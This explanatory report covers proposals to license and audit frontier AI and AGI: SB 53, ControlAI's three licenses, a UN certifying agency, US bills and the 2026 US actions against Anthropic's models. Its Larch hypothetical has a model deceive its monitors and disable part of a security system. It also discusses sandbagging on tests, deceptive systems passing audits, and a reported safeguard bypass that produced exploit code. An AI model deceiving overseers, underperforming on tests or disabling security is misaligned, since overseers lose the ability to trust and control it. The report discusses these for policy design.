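# Licensing officers and auditors for AGI: what the jobs would involve and how they compare with existing regulators

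## What licensing and auditing an AI system mean

A license is an authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. It usually carries conditions, and the authority can revoke it. An audit is an independent check of claims and practices against a standard, and it ends in a stated conclusion. States have long licensed doctors and drivers, and accountants have long audited the books of public companies. Since about 2023, researchers, legislators and some AI companies have proposed licensing and auditing the most capable AI systems, which would require people to read applications, run tests and examine company records.

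"AGI licensing officer" and "deployment auditor" are shorthand for two functions, not established job titles. A licensing officer examines applications and grants, limits, refuses or withdraws permission, or recommends one of these. A deployment auditor is an independent person or firm that checks whether an AI system in use, and the company running it, meet stated claims or rules.

### AGI and frontier models

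Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people or better, but definitions differ. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring them with the cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. A system could do well on those tests and still be unable to do most jobs, so it might meet the second definition but not the first.

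In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, president of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) observed that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. An official could hardly grant or refuse a license based on a term with no agreed definition or test.

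Rule-writers therefore mostly aim at frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a plan for outside audits of AI companies, counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, uses computing power instead. It sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, 2023) defines frontier models by danger, as highly capable models that could severely threaten public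 safety.

Over time, these definitions cover increasingly different sets of models. Toner and Fist (2023), reporting on a series of expert workshops, noted that a threshold of riskiness would eventually cover models far behind the state of the art, while a definition tied to the cutting edge would move with it. They also doubted that computing power alone could define the category, because developers would find creative ways to count it and stay under a limit. People similarly split large sums into smaller ones to avoid the reports that US banks must file on transactions above $10,000.

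In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, judged that it would almost certainly have escaped an earlier California bill that used the same threshold of 10^26 training operations. Much of the gain came from a different style of training and from giving the model longer to work on each answer, and a count of training operations captures little of that. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer to base the trigger for regulation on a company's total yearly spending on AI research or computing.

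Whichever trigger a legislature picks, it applies to few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers, since a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. The companies that say they are building AGI are in that group, and they expect to reach it by training successive frontier models. So a proposal to license AGI and a rule for frontier models now largely cover the same companies. That would change if somebody reached AGI cheaply, with a method that needed little computing power.

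### What a license can attach to

Developing a frontier model involves assembling a large cluster of specialized chips, training the model, and releasing it for people to use. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, showed how each step could need its own license, using Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would hold a license for the data center. OpenAI would apply for permission to train a model there, and again to release the finished model. A single license for release would be simpler, but it would come too late if thieves had already copied the model from a badly secured cluster.

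A license can also cover a whole company, as a banking license does. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't commit to licensing, but their argument for regulating the company also applies to licensing it. Some dangers aren't tied to a particular model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a secret training method leaking.

Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a plan by the physician Eric Bressman and co-authors to license clinical AI much as states license doctors and nurse practitioners, with supervision and continuing checks. The license would cover only the clinical use, so the same underlying model could still draft emails without one.

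The license could also belong to a person. Sharma (2025), in the *Washington University Law Review*, wants AI engineering to become a profession like medicine, so that engineers rather than their employers control the decisions that make a system safe or unsafe. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US body, holds that anyone who designs or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the licensing standards of professional engineers. Licensing would give engineers a professional duty they could cite when resisting a manager's deadline. But an engineer's license would be little evidence that a particular model is safe to release, since no single engineer may be able to know that.

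A government can require developers to disclose information without requiring them to get a license. Toner and Fist favored starting with a registry, in which developers would report their models' size, test results and security practices. SB 53 also relies on disclosure. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when releasing it, but doesn't need anyone's approval for the release.

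Permission in advance also differs from liability, under which a company acts as it sees fit and pays for any harm afterward. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), the classic economic treatment, names four factors that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, the first factor favors liability, because developers know their models better than any official does. The second and third favor licensing. SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk is a billion dollars of damage, or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, in one incident, and a harm far above that threshold could exceed what any company can pay. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may also never learn which model the attacker used. Running costs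 favor liability, because courts have work only when something has gone wrong, while a licensing office has to examine every applicant, careful or careless.

Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, adds that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, while everyone else depends on them to find those risks. This is a serious objection to relying on liability alone. Licensing has a milder version of the problem, since a developer that expects to lose its license over a bad test result has little reason to look hard. But the licensing authority can order the test or send someone else to run it. Licensing and liability can also be used together, as they are for drivers, who need a license and are still liable if they hit someone.

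### Evaluations, audits, inspections and certificates

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Suppose testers give a model 200 questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses and it gets 80 right, or 40 percent. That score doesn't establish whether anyone behaved properly. An auditor would compare it with the company's own rules. If those rules require extra safeguards above 30 percent, the auditor would check whether the company added them, who signed off, and whether the version customers use has them. Brundage and colleagues distinguish a third activity, verification, which means confirming a specific claim, such as the amount of computing power a company says it used. An audit in their sense can draw on evaluation and verification, along with documents and interviews.

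Inspection means examining something on site, usually with a legal right of entry. Food regulators, for example, take random samples along the supply chain without waiting for a complaint. Certification is a formal statement that a product meets a standard. The safety mark of the US testing firm UL, for example, appears on 22 billion products a year. In the European Union, manufacturers may themselves declare that many products comply, but an accredited outside firm, called a "notified body", must review the design of high-risk products and run tests.

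A company's own employees carry out an internal audit. They know where the records are and which procedures people skip, but they work for the company whose launch they might delay. External auditors don't have that problem, but they see only what the company or the law allows. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for audits by outsiders with deep access to non-public information, because they think public information alone is often misleading.

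How much confidence an audit deserves depends on that access and on the auditors' time and methods. Auditors in other industries distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance. With limited assurance, the auditor typically reports that nothing came to light to suggest a claim is wrong. For example, after three weeks of questioning a model from outside, testers might report that they found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. Reasonable assurance takes more work and supports a positive statement, such as that the auditors reran a sample of the company's tests, got the same results and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues extend this scale to four AI Assurance Levels. Neither limited nor reasonable assurance is a guarantee, but the public often takes an audit to rule out fraud when the auditor's task was much narrower. This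 mismatch is known as the expectations gap.

Auditors and licensing officers would spend much of their reading time on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A simple one might make three claims to argue that a model is safe to offer as a public chatbot: the model can't give a beginner useful help with a biological weapon, as tests show; where it comes close, a filter blocks the answer, as attempts to break the filter show; and staff will notice if the filter starts to fail. Setting out the argument this way lets a reader challenge each step. For example, the second claim is weak if all the testers had little experience getting around filters.

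Auditors can have three levels of access to the model itself. An auditor might suspect that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test to look less capable than it is.

- With black-box access the auditor can only put questions to the model and read the answers, perhaps noticing that it fails easy questions and passes hard ones.
- Gray-box access opens some internals and records. The auditor might read the model's written-out reasoning and find a remark that a high score would lead to restrictions.
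- White-box access covers everything, including the training data and the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The auditor could look at the computations inside the model while it answers, or retrain a copy to see whether the missing ability comes back.

### One model from training to withdrawal

Suppose a developer plans a new frontier model, Larch, in a country that has both licenses and audits. Before training starts, someone has to set the standard by deciding how secure the data center must be, which tests Larch must take, and what results are too dangerous. At present, this job is mostly undone. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a 2026 paper from an advocacy group, found that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Auditors can hold a company to its own policies, but a company that has promised only to "think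 about safety" will pass such an audit.

The developer then applies to train Larch. An examiner checks whether the security plan is strong enough for a model this valuable to thieves, and whether the company has scheduled tests at intervals during training, as Smith recommends, or only at the end. The testers start work while the model is still being trained. They may be company staff, government scientists or an outside firm.

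When training ends, the company's own engineers start using Larch to write code and run experiments, perhaps long before the public sees it. A license that covers only release would miss this internal deployment. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use. The law separately requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An auditor would compare the company's assessment with what the engineers actually let Larch do.

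The developer then applies to release the system. The examiner reviews the safety case, the testers' results and perhaps an audit report, and can approve the release, refuse it or, probably most often, approve it with conditions. Anderljung and colleagues expected release with safeguards to be the right decision in many cases.

Two months later the company updates Larch so that it can browse the web and spend ten times as long on a problem. It is now unclear whether Larch is still the model the examiner approved. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but leaves the developer to describe how it decides what is substantial. Audit findings can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each one to expire when its assumptions no longer hold. A deployment auditor would first check that customers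 are using the same model the testers saw.

Larch then deceives the people monitoring it and switches off part of a security system. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. An investigator has to work out what happened and whether it could happen again. The investigator should not be the examiner who approved the release, because the investigator may conclude that the approval was a mistake.

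If the finding is serious enough, the authority withdraws the license and the company shuts Larch off. This works only while the company keeps the weights to itself. Smith's example is Meta's Llama models, which Meta uploaded in full for anyone to download and modify. An official can't recall those copies. Even with a model like Larch, somebody would need to confirm that the company's engineers had also stopped using it.

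Someone also has to check the auditors, who may be incompetent or too close to the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation, which would formally recognize an auditor as competent and independent. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that inspects and disciplines accounting firms. Neither existed for frontier AI when they published the plan in January 2026.

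A single agency might do several of these jobs, or private firms might do most of them. Three questions apply to each job. The first is what authority the person has, including whether they can demand documents, enter a building or stop a release, and whether a court would back them. Court backing is uncertain in the United States, and *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines challenges to such approval rules under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. The second is how many staff there are for the number of models and updates and the days allowed for each. Smith thought speed might be the most important quality in a licensing body. The third is how competent the staff are. When Smith wrote, in January 2024, machine learning expertise was mainly in industry and universities and was lacking in the federal government, so many of the people best able to judge an application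 worked for the companies that would be filing one.

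## The licenses proposed for frontier AI and AGI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and withdraw the license from companies that broke safety rules. The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a similar framework in September. Under it, developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent body, test their models before release and report incidents, and the body could audit them. In July, Anderljung and colleagues had called for safety standards and registration first, with licensing as a further step that governments might need.

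Most of these people have since moved away from licensing. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. He shifted again in September 2026, when he agreed with an essay urging slower development by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company can slow down without a license, however. Hawley and Blumenthal replaced the license with compulsory federal testing in their 2025 bill. Two of Anderljung's co-authors have backed other arrangements. Tim Fist proposed the registry with Helen Toner, and Miles Brundage leads the plan for outside audits.

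### ControlAI's three licenses

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, proposes three licenses for the United States in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*.

Under ControlAI's proposal, developers would need a license to train any model using more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about twice that amount, so the license would cover models well behind today's frontier. Applicants would have to submit a detailed plan for managing the risks of developing the model and deploying it for its intended use, including a procedure for shutting it down if the risk becomes unacceptable.

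Data centers and cloud providers would need a compute license if they operate above 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and, like banks, check who their customers are. About a hundred Nvidia H100s, a chip in wide use since 2023, would reach this threshold, since each performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. Running at full speed, they would need more than three years to complete a 10^25-operation training run. The low limit makes sense if the aim is to catch developers who spread one run across many small sites, but it would also cover universities and ordinary cloud companies that will never train a frontier model.

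Companies that build products on a licensed model would need an application license. They would declare the product's purpose and the sector it serves, and seek any approval the sector already requires. A product that closely resembles a licensed one, with no significant gain in capability, would be approved automatically. ControlAI includes this tier partly to stop a company from developing a dangerous general-purpose model and then seeking approval for only one narrow use.

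ControlAI wants oversight before, during and after development, but its proposal requires no license when training ends, which is when the developer and the regulator first find out what the model can do. The training license is issued before then, and the application license covers products. A regulator could close this gap by adding a condition to the training license.

Four prohibitions apply even to models below the thresholds. An AI system must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks. Nobody may develop or deploy a system without a robust safety case for its dangerous capabilities. A system must not escape its designated environment, or access outside systems to a degree that the regulator considers unsafe, even with its developer's permission. AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems.

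Read literally, these rules leave little room for an AGI license, so for the most capable systems ControlAI's officers would mostly be enforcing a ban. A system that met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter would probably break the first prohibition, and a company whose engineers used one model to write the training code for the next would break the fourth.

The regulator would be a commission like the one that oversees US securities markets. The president would nominate members from both parties, and the Senate would confirm them. An AI Security Board of experts would define the thresholds and could order a dangerous model shut down. Companies would fund the regulator through fees, an arrangement ControlAI takes from the Food and Drug Administration. Fees spare the regulator a yearly fight over its budget. But if only five to ten companies train frontier models, each company's fee could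 be a large part of the budget, and refusing an application could reduce the regulator's income.

### A licensing officer's work on one application

ControlAI gives no staff numbers, deadlines or appeals procedure, so we can only infer an officer's work from what each license requires. Suppose the developer of Larch, the imaginary frontier model, applies for a training license.

The officer would probably begin by estimating the total computation in the planned run. The developer plans to use 50,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, the run comes to about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, roughly 16 times the threshold. The officer can check the number of chips, because the data center has its own license and its tracking records should list 50,000 chips assigned to this customer. If they list 80,000, either somebody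 made a clerical error or the developer is planning a much larger run than it declared.

The risk plan is harder to judge, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The best available evidence is the developer's previous model and a forecast of how much more capable Larch will be. Suppose the previous model could guide a beginner through 30 percent of the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the developer forecasts 45 percent for Larch. The officer would want to know how accurate the company's earlier forecasts were, and what the company will do if the real figure is 70 percent. To judge the answers, the officer would need to know how other companies' forecasts turned out, and a new agency wouldn't have that record for years.

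The shutdown procedure is easier to check because the developer can rehearse it. The officer could watch engineers shut down the previous model and time them. The officer could also ask who can order a shutdown outside working hours, and whether it would also stop copies on a partner company's servers.

The officer would then recommend a decision to the commissioners. A refusal would need reasons that could survive a lawsuit. An approval would probably carry conditions, such as pausing at set points in training to run tests, telling the regulator at once if a result exceeds the forecast, and keeping employees from using Larch until the final tests are complete.

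Once Larch is on the market, the work changes from a few large files to many small ones. A software company applies to use Larch to summarize patients' notes, and forty competitors follow with nearly identical products. Most get automatic approval, and the officer checks a sample for products that don't match their applications. The later update that lets Larch browse the web increases its capabilities, so automatic approval no longer applies. The officer also has to decide whether browsing the web counts as unsafe access to outside systems.

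If Larch later proves dangerous, the Board can order a shutdown. ControlAI's version for other countries also lets the regulator withdraw licenses, delete AI systems and prosecute developers that break the prohibitions. Keep the Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes a license enforced by the chips themselves, which would allow only a set amount of training or use before the operator needed fresh permission. The authority could turn a model off by withholding that permission, so the officer would not have to check that a company had obeyed a shutdown order. However, a fault at the licensing office could also turn the model off for every hospital and bank that relied on it.

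### A UN agency that certifies national licenses

ControlAI's regulator would have authority in only one country, and a developer could move to another. The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, has proposed a UN agency to certify national licenses for AGI. The project defines AGI as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems with strategies similar to or better than those of humans.

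The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) proposes that national authorities license each system on the basis of an independent audit. The developer would have to prove in the audit that the system is safe and aligned with recognized values, and auditors would also examine the training material for bias. After licensing, authorized outsiders could make unannounced inspections, and users would keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could reconstruct a decision.

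It isn't entirely clear what the UN agency would certify. Most of the text refers to national licensing procedures, so the agency would perhaps review one file per country every few years. But the developer's proof of safety is due "prior to UN certification of a national license", which suggests that the agency would also check individual systems. It would then need a far larger staff, with the technical skill to reassess the national regulator's decisions.

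The Millennium Project tested these ideas in an online survey from November 15 to December 31, 2023. The survey drew 338 people from 65 countries, of whom about 229 answered at least one question. They scored proposed features out of 10, and could read one another's comments and change their answers until the deadline. In the question on the agency's basic design, 70 percent gave a 9 or 10 to letting both humans and automatic systems turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules. National licensing procedures got a 9 or 10 from 39 percent. Only 29 percent scored as highly the proposal to connect the agency to every AGI, and to national governance systems, through built-in software for continuous real-time auditing.

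The respondents' comments are the only evidence of why so few backed real-time auditing. One asked who would do the auditing and which organization could be truly impartial. Another thought real-time monitoring might be possible in totalitarian countries but would be very difficult in democratic ones. A third pointed out that embedded software does little to stop developers who ignore the law. A respondent who feared that attackers could exploit an automatic off switch wanted the auditing software carefully reviewed as well.

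In another question, 55 percent of respondents gave a 9 or 10 to audit software that pauses an AGI and triggers an evaluation when it does something unexpected, so they weren't objecting to built-in software as such. The main difference is the governance software's permanent connection to governments and a UN agency, which several comments attack. That may explain the lower ratings, though this is a guess about motives. The 71 percent who rated the governance software lower weren't all opposed to it. One respondent liked the idea but gave it a 7 because it seemed unrealistic. The Millennium Project recruited respondents through its own network, so the figures may not reflect what AI experts or governments think.

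In 2025 a panel of nine experts considered certification on behalf of the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents. Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, chaired the panel, which included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to Glenn's *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, the panel asked for a global observatory to track progress toward AGI, a framework convention, and an international system to certify AGI as secure and trustworthy. Certifiers would verify that a system is aligned with human values, under control and not deceptive. The panel asked only for a feasibility study of a UN agency.

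Certifying that a system isn't deceptive may be beyond any current auditor, since a deceptive system might behave well during the audit. One respondent to the 2023 survey found it hard to see what could count as proof of alignment, since people can't prove their own to each other. Another suggested first requiring proof that a system doesn't cross a few "red lines", such as self-replication or advising terrorists on biological weapons, behaviors an inspector could at least test for.

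People who propose an international AI agency often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. National regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors, and the IAEA reviews a regulator's work only when that country's government asks. An AI agency that certified every national licensing system would therefore go further than the IAEA does for nuclear power.

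An IAEA inspector checks a country's declaration of its nuclear material by counting fuel assemblies, examining seals and camera recordings, and taking swabs that can reveal undeclared enrichment. The agency looks for the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. Counting can't reveal the theft of a model's weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. Chips are more like plutonium, since they are physical objects that come from a few factories. In the survey, 42 percent of respondents rated a treaty that would put the most powerful AI chips in a limited number of internationally supervised centers as effective or very effective. Inspectors there could count the chips, but they would need other evidence to know what the chips were computing.

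The IAEA also depends on governments for access and enforcement. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Two of them, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers, so a UN AGI agency would have the least power in the countries with the most AI development to inspect.

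### Licensing bills in the US Congress

None of the three main frontier AI bills introduced in Congress in 2025 and 2026 would let an official refuse permission to release a model. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate in September 2025. In July 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte, the Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House. On July 23 the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models, as reported in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* gives the revenue threshold and fines in the Lieu-Moran bill.

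| | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | More than 10^26 training operations | The same, with heavier duties as revenue and AI spending rise | At least $500 million in annual revenue from a covered model |
| Duty before release | Join federal testing and hand over requested materials | Publish a report; large developers must also register and pay a fee | Maintain the means to slow, suspend or shut down the model |
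| Power to stop a model | None beyond enforcing the duty to take part | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Department of Homeland Security, after catastrophic harm |
| Largest daily fine | No upper limit; at least $1 million | $10 million for defying an emergency order | $20 million for defying a shutdown order |

The Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to a license. A developer that refused to take part in the Department of Energy's testing program could not lawfully release its model, and the department could demand the code, the training data and the weights. Its testers would try to break the model's safeguards as a sophisticated attacker would, and send the developer a formal report. But the bill sets no standard that a model must pass, so a developer that complied fully could release its model immediately after a terrible report.

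In practice the department might have more power than that. The bill doesn't define participation or set a deadline for finishing the tests. If officials decided that a developer hasn't participated until testing is complete, they could delay a release for months, unless a court overruled them. Under the bill, the department would also recommend a permanent system within 360 days, including licensing requirements, so Hawley and Blumenthal have largely postponed the decision on licensing.

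The FRONTIER Act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement mostly covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. No official can reject an accurate statement, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing.

The bill does create one real licensing job, but the applicants are auditors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. An applicant for this license would submit its testing methods, staff qualifications and procedure for getting problems fixed. The licensing officer would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. The under secretary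 would have to revoke the license if the organization's methods became obsolete. The under secretary would also have to revoke it if models the organization had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the organization had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act.

The bill's weak point is its definition of acceptable risk. It requires enough risk reduction that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits, with a one in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people. That is 100 expected deaths. At $13 million per life, roughly the value the US Department of Transportation uses, the expected loss is $1.3 billion, so the model passes easily. Many people would reject that tradeoff. Nobody can measure such a probability with any precision either, so two honest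 verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

WLRN reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, which would leave no superintelligent systems to license. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reported that a bipartisan group of Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators also considered using federal courts to block unsafe models. Under a license, the developer has to persuade an official before release. If the government has to go to court instead, it may need to build its case in the few weeks before a launch, when the developer holds most of the evidence.

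A 2024 Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to guard against chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats (Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). It lapsed with that Congress, as the current bills will if they haven't passed by January 2027. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote in September, but that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax.

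### The objections to licensing

Writers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, have objected that licensing entrenches large firms. Application costs are mostly fixed. A compliance team that costs $10 million a year is 0.1% of the budget of a company spending $10 billion on AI, but it could be a startup's whole budget. Large firms also have the lawyers and former officials to influence what the license requires.

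Supporters can reply that a high threshold exempts small firms, and that training costs already keep most of them from building frontier models. This argument works well for the FRONTIER Act, whose verification duty applies only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion. It is much weaker for ControlAI's proposal, whose compute license would cover operators with as few as about a hundred chips and whose application license would cover even a two-person startup building on someone else's model. Automatic approval would help the startup only if its product resembled an existing one, so the most original products would wait longest.

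Another objection follows from a Carnegie Endowment paper in which Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company. They would keep some rules about models and uses but focus on a developer's procedures and activities. An officer would then study the company's security, staff and decisions throughout the year. Larch's updates would matter less, because the officer wouldn't need to decide after each one whether Larch was still the same model.

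A well-run company can still build a dangerous model, and under a license that covers only the company, nobody outside would have to examine that model before release. A spending threshold can also miss a developer that finds a cheap method. The FRONTIER Act makes this worse by allowing the under secretary to raise its thresholds but not to lower them. A regulator could license the company and also require approval for its riskiest releases, but it would then have to pay for both kinds of work.

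Supporters of private governance argue that competing private organizations would keep up with the technology better than a government office would. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard while leaving verifiers free to improve their methods. A private firm can also pay salaries closer to those at AI companies and replace a useless test without a new regulation.

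But developers would choose and pay their verifiers, and might prefer the one that finds the fewest problems. The bill relies on the threat of revoking a verifier's license to prevent this. It also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for death or serious injury from willful misconduct, so losing its license would be the main risk for a careless verifier. The government would therefore need officials who could recognize poor verification before a disaster exposed it. These officials would need much of the same expertise as officers who license models, though the government might need fewer of them.

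In the US, licensing could also conflict with the First Amendment, which makes courts suspicious of any rule that requires permission before speaking. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A researcher who publishes an algorithm would have a strong claim to the same protection. The claim is weaker for a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that no person can read as an argument and that serve mainly to make a machine work. A license for running a large training cluster or releasing a model is therefore easier to defend in court than one for publishing research. ControlAI's prohibition on AI systems that improve other AI systems could face a First Amendment challenge if officials applied it to published methods.

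When a license does restrict speech, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship, requires the licensing agency to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and it requires prompt review by a court. ControlAI's plan sets no deadline for decisions, so Congress would have to add one.

Administrative law adds further limits. Before withdrawing a license, a federal agency must normally warn the holder in writing and give it a chance to comply, except in cases of willful violation or when public safety requires otherwise. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. A developer's lawyers could easily dispute the meaning of a phrase such as "surpass human intelligence in general tasks", and a judge would decide what it meant.

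Congress can meet many of these objections by writing the procedure into the law, as the FRONTIER Act does for emergency orders. The commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, the secretary would have 30 days to decide, and the government would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The act would also make this the only way for the executive branch to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so it could no longer use export-control orders for that purpose, as it did in June 2026.

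Even with these safeguards, a developer could not challenge a preliminary order in court until the secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model offline for weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. But if judges could suspend the order on the first day, a dangerous model might stay in use during the case.

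## How the US government controlled model releases in 2026

Congress hasn't passed a licensing law for AI, but in June 2026 the Trump administration began deciding which frontier models companies could release, and to whom. An order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models for more than two weeks. OpenAI then limited a new model to about 20 customers at the government's request.

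### An executive order that disclaimed licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could ask whether a model qualified and, if it did, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". They could also help officials choose those partners. Companies that run power grids or hospitals could then look for flaws in their own software before attackers had access to the model.

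The 30 days come before the first outside partners get the model, which may be earlier than the public release. A developer that gave its partners access for a month before releasing the model publicly would release it about two months after giving it to the government.

Tech Policy Press reported that a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days and that some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". Both the draft and the final order reject that comparison. Under the final text, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. However, this disclaimer applies only to that section. A later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic ten days after the signing.

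### The letters to Anthropic

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

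Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The company needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account. The requirement included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in a lawsuit to obtain the government's records. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

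Bloomberg reported that Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. But a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said he cited a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Both accounts can be right, since Lutnick could name a type of risk without giving evidence that these models posed it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass.

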